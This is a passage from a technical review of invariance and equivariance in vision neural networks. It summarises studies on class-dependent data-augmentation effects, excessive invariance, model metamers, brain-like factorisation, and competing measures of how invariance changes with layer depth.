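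The transformers learned invariance to shifts and changes of scale from few copies, and to rotations from somewhat more. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that alter angles, such as shearing, were harder still. Transformers trained on small shifts, rotations or changes of scale remained approximately invariant when tested on larger ones. This again depended on the architecture, since DeepSets, a simpler network for sets of points, did little better than random guessing on the larger shifts.

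Each transformer block contains an attention step, in which every point receives a weighted average of information from all the points, and a residual connection, which adds the block's input to the result. The three transformations appear to involve different parts of this design:

- **Rotation.** The attention weights depend on products between pairs of points. The ordinary inner product of two points depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so it does not change when the whole shape rotates. In the trained transformer, the attention weights stayed nearly the same under rotation.
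- **Shifts.** Attention often settled on a single landmark point, and its output tended to oppose the block's input, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. Points at 2 and 5 on a line, measured from the first, are at 0 and 3. After a shift by 10 they are at 12 and 15, but still at 0 and 3 from the landmark.
- **Scale.** A normalisation step subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same result. The residual connection bypasses this step and lets information about size through, but the trained transformer made the attention output much larger, which drowned most of it out.

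Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the transformer to check whether these parts were enough. A network could classify the shapes and ignore shifts at the same time if it had attention and residual connections, but not if it lacked the residual connections. They have not yet intervened on the mechanisms in a full trained transformer to see whether its invariance disappears.

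It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs. Shifting a cloud of points adds the same amount to every point's coordinates, whereas shifting a photograph moves its content to different pixels. Changes in brightness and contrast are closer to the point-cloud case, because subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation removes them exactly, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range.

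## The view that representations should keep information about the transformation

Some researchers doubt that networks should be fully invariant, whether through an invariance term or varied training data. In their view, a good representation preserves how an object appears as well as what it is. A tilt or a change of colour may be irrelevant to one class but decisive for another, and a later task may need information that an invariant network has discarded.

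### Transformations that do not suit every class

Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and transforming a photograph can also change its correct label in subtler ways. Training on ImageNet usually includes random crops that keep between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and "wheel" is a separate class.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet50 with different minimum crop sizes, 20 times for each size. As the minimum fell from 100% to 8%, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes. Random crops in the original training lowered accuracy on one of those classes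 from 70% to 30%.

Balestriero and colleagues prove that if a transformation changes an image's correct label but training keeps the old one, a network that fits all the transformed training images perfectly must be wrong about some of them. To see which classes are at risk, they ran crops of different sizes through six pretrained networks. The networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the image, but began to fail on others when the crop still contained about half of it.

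The problem affects a minority of classes. By their statistical test, random crops brought no improvement for 4.5% of classes in ResNet50 and 1.0% in a vision transformer. The problem is also not specific to invariance. Weight decay involves no transformation, yet it brought no improvement for 30.3% of classes in ResNet50.

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harms, those classes got worse at the same pace as before. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. If cropping turns photographs labelled "car" into close-ups of wheels, the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help, because the misleading images come from the car class.

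They therefore used milder crops for the classes that had the most additional false positives, meaning images the network wrongly assigned to those classes. For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that gave the fewest false positives and missed images combined. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Crops in training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
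|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes with the most new false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the affected classes had lost relative to mild crops, with almost no loss on the other classes. Kirichenko and colleagues apparently chose the limits using the same validation images on which they report accuracy, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

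They also found that much of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several objects or fit two classes equally well. When any plausible label counts as correct, the average drop in accuracy for the 50 most affected classes shrinks from five percentage points to one, and accuracy on barn spiders is highest with the strongest crops. Even then, 37 classes still lost more than four points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so four points is two photographs, and chance may explain some of these losses.

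About 53% of the confusions that strong crops made worse were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and 16% involved classes with practically the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines how methods that combine two training images affect classes differently. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats training as a two-player game to narrow the range of accuracies across classes.

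A defender of invariance can accept all of this. A crop that leaves only the wheel of a car does not preserve identity, so a network should not be invariant to it. The class-level losses are a reason to choose transformations carefully, but they do not show that a network should keep information about how a dog is tilted in an image.

### Tasks that need the discarded information

Networks trained on ImageNet often serve as a starting point for other tasks, some of which depend on position or colour. A program that locates the corners of a mouth cannot use a representation that is the same wherever the mouth is.

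Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three ResNet50 networks with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. The "spatial" network used only crops and flips, the "appearance" network used only colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the "default" network used all of these. They measured the cosine similarity between the features of 1,000 photographs and those of transformed copies, where 1 means complete invariance. For rotation, the spatial network scored 0.70 and the appearance network 0.09. For changes of hue, the spatial network scored 0.42 and the appearance network 0.99. The default network scored between the two on both, with 0.45 for rotation and 0.93 for hue. None of the networks was trained on rotated images, so the spatial network's tolerance of crops and flips extended to a related transformation.

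They tested the features on later tasks by freezing the networks and training linear models on top. The first three rows of the table show classification accuracy. The other rows show R², the share of the variation in facial landmark or body joint positions that the linear model predicted.

| Later task | Default | Spatial | Appearance | All three combined | Three default networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
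| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Caltech-101 objects | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Facial landmarks, 300W | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Facial landmarks, CelebA | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

On flowers, the appearance network did no better than an untrained network, which scored 0.21. The appearance network was also weak on Caltech-101, so training without crops seems to hurt recognition in general. But its score fell much further on flowers, as one would expect from a network that ignores colour.

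Ericsson and colleagues conclude that different tasks benefit from opposite invariances. The 300W landmark result supports this strongly, because the appearance network scored four times as high as the spatial network and clearly beat the default network. The body-pose result does not, because the appearance and spatial networks' scores, 0.24 and 0.25, are within measurement error of each other and the default network beat both.

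Their remedy is to join the features of all three networks into one longer vector, so that a linear model can use whichever features suit the task. This gave the best average over the six tasks, 0.71, but part of the gain comes from having more features. Joining the features of three default networks gave 0.69 and was nearly as good on every task except 300W. Running three networks takes about three times as much computation as running one.

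### Networks that ignore changes to the object

Too much invariance can also harm recognition itself. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for cases where people see a different object but the network's output stays the same. Most work on adversarial perturbations concerns the opposite failure, in which networks are too sensitive.

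Researchers built an invertible network, which converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains and can also convert the list back into the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest play no part in classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet18. A gradient-based search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet152, so the unusual architecture was not the cause.

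Jacobsen and colleagues blame the classification loss, which a network can minimize by using just enough information to predict the label, without using all the relevant information. The minimal representations that Achille and Soatto describe have the same drawback. If a single pixel reveals the class of every training image, a representation that contains only that pixel is both sufficient and minimal, even though it leaves out the object.

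They tested almost exactly this case by adding one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, placed so that its location revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images. When the test images lacked the pixel, the ResNet misclassified 73.8% of them and the invertible network misclassified 57.1%.

Their remedy adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the label from the numbers that the first one ignores:

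L = CE(class scores) − CE(second classifier)

CE is the ordinary classification loss. The second classifier is trained to raise L by predicting the label as well as it can, while the main network is trained to lower L, which means removing information about the class from the ignored numbers. Because the main network is invertible, it cannot destroy this information and has to move it into the class scores. Together with a further term that stabilises training, this training lowered the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where the background texture revealed the class during training, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%.

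Replacing one object with another is not an identity-preserving transformation, so these failures do not show that tolerance to tilts or shifts is harmful. A network can ignore a digit's shape and still react strongly to its tilt. But training a network to tolerate one kind of change can make it too tolerant of another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to overlook changes that alter the true label. Some perturbations within the permitted size turn the image into a different object, so it is a mistake to keep the label fixed for all of them, just as it is for all rotations of a 6, since a half turn makes it a 9.

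Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied more generally which images a network treats as equivalent. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural photograph. They call the resulting image a model metamer. If people share all of the network's invariances, they should recognise the same object in the metamer as in the photograph.

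In each experiment, about 20 people sorted metamers into 16 categories. They usually recognised metamers from early layers, which resembled the original photographs. Metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on them for all ten standard networks tested. Self-supervised networks failed in much the same way, including SimCLR, which is explicitly trained for invariance to crops and colour changes.

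Other networks could not recognise most of these late-layer images either. Feather and colleagues infer that many of the invariances are specific to an individual network rather than required for object recognition. Reducing the distortion caused by downsampling, as Zhang had proposed for shift tolerance, made metamers from AlexNet's middle layers much easier to recognise. Adversarial training also made late-layer metamers easier to recognise, though still not as recognisable as photographs.

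Jacobsen's test and the metamer test detect different failures, so the benefit of adversarial training need not contradict Jacobsen's result. Jacobsen searched for small changes that alter the object, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and could arrive at any matching image. A network could improve on one test and get worse on the other. Metamers are also weak evidence about ordinary transformations, because noise-like images are far from anything that tilting or dimming a photograph can produce. A network that simply copied its input would pass the metamer test, so passing is not an achievement in itself.

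### What the visual cortex retains

The original reason to expect invariance came from the brain, where tolerance to changes in position and size grows along the ventral stream. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes why this tolerance is useful. If neurons respond to a particular face wherever it appears, an animal that has learned to associate the face with a reward can immediately apply that knowledge to other views.

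However, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) found in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* that the population of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex also encodes an object's position, size and pose, more explicitly than earlier areas do. If IT were fully invariant, it would encode these properties less explicitly than earlier areas. The population can still support recognition across positions if it represents identity and position in different ways. For example, a neuron can keep preferring faces to cars after a shift in position, even though it responds less strongly to both.

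Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, give this idea a precise form. They distinguish invariance to a property, such as position, from factorisation, which means that the property affects the responses in separate directions from everything else:

invariance = 1 − V / V_all

factorisation = 1 − V_overlap / V

V is the variance in the responses when only position changes, and V_all is the variance from all properties together. V_overlap is the part of V along the directions in which the other properties mainly vary.

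Suppose identity changes only the first of two neurons, with a variance of 6, and position changes only the second, with a variance of 4. Invariance to position is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, and factorisation is 1, because position doesn't affect the neuron that varies with identity. If position instead affects both neurons equally, with a variance of 2 in each, invariance is still 0.6, but factorisation falls to 0.5, and a shift of the object can look like a change of identity.

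In recordings from monkeys, both invariance and factorisation increased from area V4 to IT. To test whether factorisation matters, Lindsey and Issa rotated the average responses to different objects in the data so that these averages varied along the same directions as the responses to different views of one object. This left invariance unchanged but made it much harder for a classifier to identify the object. Invariance alone therefore does not explain how well a classifier can identify objects from IT responses.

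Lindsey and Issa compared many neural networks with 12 datasets of brain activity and recognition behaviour from monkeys and people. Networks with more factorised representations matched the data better, and this held for every property the researchers examined. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with a better match, but invariance to object pose and camera viewpoint was not, and was sometimes associated with a worse one. They varied "lighting" by adjusting brightness, contrast and colour, and "viewpoint" by taking crops of different sizes and positions. For the transformations common in data augmentation, the results therefore favour ignoring brightness but retaining position and scale. The evidence from networks is correlational, as Lindsey and Issa acknowledge, so it doesn't establish that factorisation causes the better match.

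An earlier experiment might seem to favour invariance. In *Deep neural networks trained with heavier data augmentation*, Hernández-García, Mehrer and colleagues (2018) trained a larger version of All-CNN and a wide residual network on ImageNet with either light or heavier augmentation. Light augmentation consisted of flips, crops and small shifts, and heavier augmentation added rotation, scaling, shear, and changes in contrast and brightness. They measured how differently each network responded to the two images in every pair from a set of 92, and compared these differences with those in brain scans of IT from 15 people who had viewed the same images. Heavier augmentation made both networks significantly more similar to human IT, even though it lowered their classification accuracy.

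This shows that training on more varied images can make a network more brain-like, at least for two architectures and a small set of isolated objects. The experiment did not measure invariance, so it does not show that invariance was the reason. In the later tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, similar augmentation left the invariance scores close to those of raw pixels. Hernández-García and colleagues suggest instead that varied images more closely resemble human visual experience, but they do not identify the mechanism.

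### Training views to differ in a predictable way

Yerxa and colleagues turned the idea of structured variation into a training objective, which they call contrastive-equivariant learning. Ordinary contrastive training draws new random transformations for every image. Contrastive-equivariant learning instead pairs different images, such as a dog and a ship, and applies the same two transformations to both. Each image then has a view A and a view B, and the change from A to B is the same for the dog as for the ship.

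The network has two projection heads. One receives the usual loss. In the other, the program subtracts the output for view B from the output for view A and applies the same kind of loss to these differences. If darkening a photograph moves the dog's output from (3, 1) to (2, 1), it should also move the ship's from (0, 5) to (−1, 5). In effect, a transformation should add the same vector to the output whatever the image shows. The loss also pushes apart the differences that belong to different transformations. A fully invariant network would fail this requirement, because all its differences would be zero. The total loss is

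L = (1 − λ) L_invariant + λ L_equivariant

The program never has to tell the network which transformation it applied, only which images share one.

They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three base losses, including SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and seven values of λ from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, classification accuracy fell severely. A linear model could predict which transformation had produced a view more easily from the equivariant networks than from those trained with λ = 0. The effects of crops and colour changes also became more separate, although the networks were not trained directly for this.

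The networks also became better at predicting the responses of IT neurons in monkeys. For every base loss and all four sets of recordings, at least one equivariant network predicted the responses better than the invariant one. This criterion is lenient, since any of six equivariant networks could meet it, but the improvement held over a fairly wide range of λ, and changing λ made about four times as much difference as changing the base loss. After longer training, the best network outperformed all of the roughly 250 models on a public leaderboard at the time. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations Lindsey and Issa report, because Yerxa and colleagues changed the objective and kept the architecture and dataset fixed.

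Scores of this kind may still not distinguish well between networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) concludes that the most brain-like parts of networks' representations are common to many networks, whatever their individual characteristics. Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a network predicted IT responses and how easily people recognised its metamers.

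Equivariant training did not improve classification on ImageNet. On six other classification datasets, its effect depended on how much data the network had trained on. With a 100-class subset of ImageNet, equivariant training raised accuracy in 14 of the 18 comparisons in Yerxa and colleagues' table (they count 15). With the full dataset, it raised accuracy in five, lowered it in nine and made no difference in four. Yerxa and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the full dataset may already be near the limit on these tasks, or that a large and diverse training set makes it less useful to deliberately preserve information about the transformation. Because all six datasets test classification, the results do not show how equivariant training would affect tasks such as locating facial landmarks, where the network must predict a position.

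## Does invariance grow with depth? Why the measures disagree

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether networks become more invariant from one layer to the next. Hernández-García and colleagues found that the invariance score stayed close to that of raw pixels throughout the network. Other measures rise towards the output, even in networks trained only on labels and augmented images. Much of the conflict comes from the measures. Some count a feature that has moved as changed, and some cover only the last few layers.

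### When a feature only moves

For example, a feature map might have four positions and a filter that responds to dogs' ears. If the ear in a photograph is at the first position, the activations are (1, 0, 0, 0). If the photograph shifts by one position, they become (0, 1, 0, 0). The invariance score uses the mean squared difference between these activations, which is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. The table compares this difference with the distance to other photographs.

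| Second image | Activations | Distance from (1, 0, 0, 0) | Distance after averaging each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, shifted | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different photograph, ear elsewhere | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different photograph, no ear | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If the average distance to other images is also 0.5, the invariance score is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. The shift also counts as a bigger change than the ear disappearing. But the map has only moved, as it should in an equivariant layer, and its average is 0.25 before and after the shift.

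This could explain part of the flat scores, because Hernández-García and colleagues measured the outputs of convolutional layers and blocks, and All-CNN averages its feature maps only after the last of these layers. This explanation is an inference from how the score works, not an experimental result.

This explanation is most plausible for the early layers. On a 32 by 32 map, the shifts used for measurement move a feature by 1.6 positions, and the rotations move a feature near the edge by about three. Raw pixels are less sensitive to such movements because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, whereas an edge-detecting filter may respond strongly along a thin line and hardly at all beside it. An early layer could therefore score no better than the pixels even if its output simply shifted with the image.

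In All-CNN's later layers, the maps have only about 8 positions in each direction, so the same shift moves a feature by 0.4 positions. If the activations changed smoothly, (1, 0, 0, 0) would become (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The distance would be 0.08 and the score 0.84, which is far from flat. Real maps may change less smoothly because, as Zhang showed, layers that skip positions can destroy a pattern when it shifts. That would be a real sensitivity of the network, not an artefact of the score.

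Movement also cannot explain sensitivity to brightness and contrast, both of which changed in every test view. When Hernández-García and colleagues added their invariance term, the same kinds of layers scored much higher on the same measure. So the moving-feature effect probably accounts for some of the low scores, mainly in early layers, but not all of them. Computing the score on ordinary networks separately from the full maps and from their averages would show how much the effect contributes.

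### SEIS: telling moved information from lost information

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, introduced a pair of scores that separate these cases. SEIS stands for subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores. The calculation for one layer works as follows:

1. Run a batch of images and their transformed copies through the network, and keep the layer's feature maps.
2. Arrange the originals' activations in a table with one row for each position on the map and one column for each combination of image and filter. Make a second table for the copies.
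3. In each table, find the main patterns across positions. Keep those that account for 99% of the variation and discard the rest as noise.
4. Find a weighted sum of the positions in the first table, and another in the second, that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the columns. Then find further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

If the i-th pair has correlation ρᵢ and weights wᵢ and vᵢ, and there are r pairs, the scores are

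S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score is high if a linear calculation can recover the original's spatial information from the copy. The invariance score is high only if that information also stays at the same positions.

Suppose every image in the four-position example shifts by one place, with the last position wrapping around to the first. For every image, the activation at position 1 in the first table then equals the activation at position 2 in the second table. A sum that uses only position 1 therefore has a correlation of 1 with a sum that uses only position 2, so this pair adds 1 to the equivariance total. The pair adds nothing to the invariance total because the weights of the two sums, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), have a cosine of 0.

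Lin and colleagues checked the invariance and equivariance scores on real activations from a convolutional layer that had processed handwritten digits. They transformed the feature maps directly, so they knew what the scores should show. Both scores were close to 1 for unchanged maps and near zero for random maps. When the maps were shifted, rescaled or rotated, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply.

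The printed formula compares the weights on the patterns from step 3, but each table has its own patterns. If all the maps move by one position, the patterns move with them and the weights can stay the same, so the formula could return an invariance of 1. But invariance fell in the test, so Lin and colleagues probably convert the weights back to positions before comparing them, though the formula doesn't make this step clear.

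The method also fits a single linear relationship to the whole batch, so it works best when all the images undergo the same transformation. If each image were tilted by a different random amount, even a perfectly equivariant layer would score below 1.

### What SEIS found

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and measured its equivariance and invariance to rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and scale changes of up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. Invariance rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to about 0.34 in the deepest. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 epochs.

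They then compared networks trained with and without affine augmentation, where the augmentation used the same range of transformations as the measurement. The last column of the table is invariance divided by equivariance. This ratio is the average cosine between the paired weights, with strongly correlated pairs counting for more, and it shows how well the positions line up.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Equivariance | Invariance | Ratio |
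|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, first experiment | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Deepest layer, no affine augmentation | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Deepest layer, affine augmentation | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Lin and colleagues do not explain why the 0.34 from the first experiment matches neither 0.28 nor 0.41. Still, invariance rose with depth even without affine augmentation, and augmentation raised it further. Most of the gain from augmentation seems to have come from a stronger correlation between original and copy, because the invariance score grew by 46% but the ratio grew by only 6%.

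SEIS invariance and the invariance score both fall when a map moves, so their treatment of movement cannot explain why only SEIS rises with depth. Other differences may matter more. SEIS uses correlation, which ignores changes in overall response strength. If the copy's activations are all double the original's, the correlation is still 1, but the squared difference can be large. SEIS also discards weak patterns as noise. Lin and colleagues did not change brightness or contrast, and they compared deep layers with early layers, whereas Hernández-García and colleagues compared every layer with the pixels.

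Some of the rise may also come from the shrinking maps. In the version of ResNet-18 usually trained on CIFAR images, the maps shrink from 32 by 32 positions to 4 by 4, so the largest shift moves a feature by 1.6 positions at first and 0.2 at the end. Small maps also make chance alignment more likely. The average absolute cosine between two unrelated lists of numbers is about 0.20 for lists of 16 and about 0.025 for lists of 1,024. The ratio in the deepest layer is 0.62, well above 0.20, so chance cannot explain the whole rise.

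A further experiment fits the idea that classifiers have little reason to keep features in place. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one set of photographs to classify them, to segment them (label every pixel), or to do both. In the layer just before the output stages, the network trained on both tasks had the highest equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22), while the network trained only to classify scored lowest on both measures. Lin and colleagues attribute the classifier's low scores to the averaging at its end, which makes a feature's position on the map irrelevant. A network can therefore have low SEIS invariance before averaging and a much more invariant representation after it.

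The rise with depth is weaker in some other architectures. Lin and colleagues applied SEIS to networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs from ten easily recognised classes. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51, and invariance reached only 0.14 at the end of the network. Invariance reached 0.28 in EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, but stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 in all layers of a vision transformer. In MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across patches and within them, invariance rose from 0.03 to 0.12 and then settled near 0.09.

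Lin and colleagues measured the transformer's patches and left out the class token, an extra vector that collects information from the whole image and that classification usually depends on. The low scores therefore concern the part of the network that keeps track of location. They do not contradict the finding by Bouchacourt and colleagues that a vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNet18 in the next-to-last layer.

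### How far apart are different images?

Kvinge and colleagues measure invariance with a quantity they call empirical equivariance deviation. For a set of transformations such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, they compute the representation of every rotated copy of an image and average these representations. The deviation is the typical distance from that average:

E = (1/M) · average of ‖f₁(gx) − f̄₁(x)‖ over all images x and transformations g

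Here f₁(gx) is the representation of a transformed copy, f̄₁(x) is the average over all the copies, and M is the average distance between different images. An E of 0 means perfect invariance. For example, a representation might be a single number, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 2 for four rotations of a photograph. The average is 2, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean distance is 0.5, so E is 0.1 if M is 5.

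Dividing by M cancels the overall scale of the features, as the division in the invariance score does. It also accounts for how well the network separates different images. If two networks scatter the copies of a digit 4 equally widely, but only one keeps them apart from other digits, Kvinge and colleagues regard that one as more invariant.

This choice can change which network appears more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and compared them with networks whose architecture has 45-degree rotations built in. Measured by cosine similarity, the networks with built-in rotations were more invariant without normalisation, but the ordinary networks were more invariant with it. They suggest that the networks with built-in rotations cluster the copies of a digit more tightly, while the ordinary ones spread different digits further apart.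 Measured by Euclidean distance, the networks with built-in rotations remained more invariant even after normalisation.

Normalisation also helps explain why networks with random weights have more invariant output probabilities than trained networks, but less invariant features. Kvinge and colleagues divide by M only for the features. For the probabilities, they use the KL divergence between each copy's probabilities and the average, so a network that gives every image nearly the same probabilities scores as highly invariant.

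For the convolutional layers, Kvinge and colleagues used a version of the measure that allows for movement by rotating the original image's feature maps by the same angle as the image before comparing them with the rotated image's maps. Apart from a small jump at the start of training, the ordinary networks did not become more equivariant by this measure in any layer, although their final features and output probabilities became more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues also looked for filters that were rotated copies of one another, as in the built-in architecture, and found no sign that augmentation had produced them. They conclude that the invariance of ordinary networks arises mainly in the final layers.

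Training does not always increase invariance even there. On overhead photographs of ships, networks that started from random weights became slightly less invariant to rotation as they trained. Networks that started from ImageNet weights became slightly more invariant, but remained less invariant than the first group. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the first group learned some rotation-invariant features early, then replaced them with features that classified the ships better.

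### Measuring one unit at a time

A layer's average can hide large differences between its units. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this in 2009 with a measure based on how often a unit "fires", meaning that its activation exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the unit fires for 1% of images in general, then compared this rate with its firing rate on transformed versions of selected images. They scored a network by averaging only the most invariant units in its deepest layer, assuming that different units may be invariant to different transformations.

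Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that there is no clear way to choose the threshold or the share of units to keep. They use variances instead. For each unit, they make a table with one row per image and one column per transformation:

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Image 2 | 10 | 12 |

The variance is 2 within each row and 18 within each column. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised variance of 2/18, or about 0.11. A value of 0 means that the transformation doesn't change the unit's response, and a value of 1 means that the response varies as much with the transformation as with a change of image.

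The average squared difference between pairs of values is twice their variance, so this ratio is closely related to the one in the invariance score. But the invariance score adds up the differences over all units before dividing, while Quiroga and colleagues divide first and then average over the layer. Suppose one unit has a variance of 9 under transformation and 10 between images, and another has variances of 0.1 and 1. Their ratios are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Adding the variances first gives 9.1/11, or 0.83, so the same layer looks much less invariant, because the unit with large activations dominates the sums.

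For convolutional layers, Quiroga and colleagues average the variances over all positions of a map before dividing. They warn that treating each position as a separate unit can give misleading results, for example at the edges of the map. But their averaging does not solve the problem of moving features, because they still compute the variances position by position. They suggest comparing whole maps with a distance designed for images.

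Quiroga and colleagues tested the measures on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with increasing amounts of rotation, rescaling or shifting. Normalised variance showed more invariance in networks trained with more augmentation, while the firing measure often showed less. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the firing measure, because they estimated its thresholds from a bell curve to save memory. They also tried a statistical test of whether a unit is exactly invariant, but it rejected nearly every unit and so could not distinguish between networks.

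Invariance increased mostly in the fully connected layers near the output, and only occasionally, and by less, in the last convolutional layers. This may explain much of the conflict with the flat scores, because All-CNN has no fully connected layers, and Hernández-García and colleagues measured only convolutional layers and blocks in the other two networks. They would have missed any invariance that arose later.

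Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of a network from different random weights and found nearly the same pattern of invariance across layers each time, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to one training run. It changed with the dataset and the type of transformation, and was largely in place after the first one or two epochs.

Invariance therefore seems to grow with depth in many convolutional networks, but mostly in the last layers. Hernández-García and colleagues' result still holds for the maps. A model that uses these maps directly for a later task may have to handle the differences between views, even if the original network's last layers remove them.

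### Equally useful codes with different similarity matrices

Researchers also use representational similarity matrices, which list how similar a network's responses are for every pair of images. They can compare these matrices between networks of different sizes, or between a network and a brain, without matching individual units. Hernández-García, Mehrer and colleagues used matrices of dissimilarities instead, and found that heavier augmentation made networks more similar to the human inferior temporal cortex.

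*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two equally useful representations can have different matrices. Its simplest example has four neurons that respond to a direction on a circle, such as an object's orientation. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

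If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an input at 0 degrees produces the responses (1, 0, 0, 0) and an input at 90 degrees produces (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the responses neuron by neuron and adding the products gives a similarity of 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, the responses become (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and the similarity rises to 0.5. In general, the similarity is sin φ · cos φ when the preferred directions turn by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees.

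Both sets of neurons contain the same information, and a weighted sum of either set's responses can recover the direction exactly. A researcher who saw only the matrices might still conclude that one network separates the two inputs and the other partly merges them.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the matrix stays the same only if transforming the input rotates or reflects all the responses together, so equivariance through any other linear map is not enough. The two representations are equally useful only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If upright objects had a special meaning, the choice of preferred directions could matter.

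The effect shrinks quickly when more neurons cover the circle with equally broad responses. For n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity varies by (2/n) · tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. The effect shrinks much less if each neuron also responds to a narrower range of directions. Training can also leave a large network with few effective neurons. In one simulation, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of 15 neurons.

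To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between two fixed rotations correlated with where on the circle a network's neurons had settled (0.76), but the quality of the reproductions did not (0.03). The more two networks differed in where their neurons had settled, the less similar their matrices were (a correlation of −0.91).

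They also found that the matrices of three pretrained vision models changed with the starting angle of a series of rotated images. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models. Ordinary photographs do not show objects equally often at every angle, so how much the effect distorts comparisons based on such photographs is uncertain.

### Can similarity measures detect augmentation?

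In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures of how similar two networks' representations are. One of their six tests was whether a measure can tell apart networks trained with different amounts of augmentation. For each type of network, they trained one group of five at each amount, varying only the random starting point within a group. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

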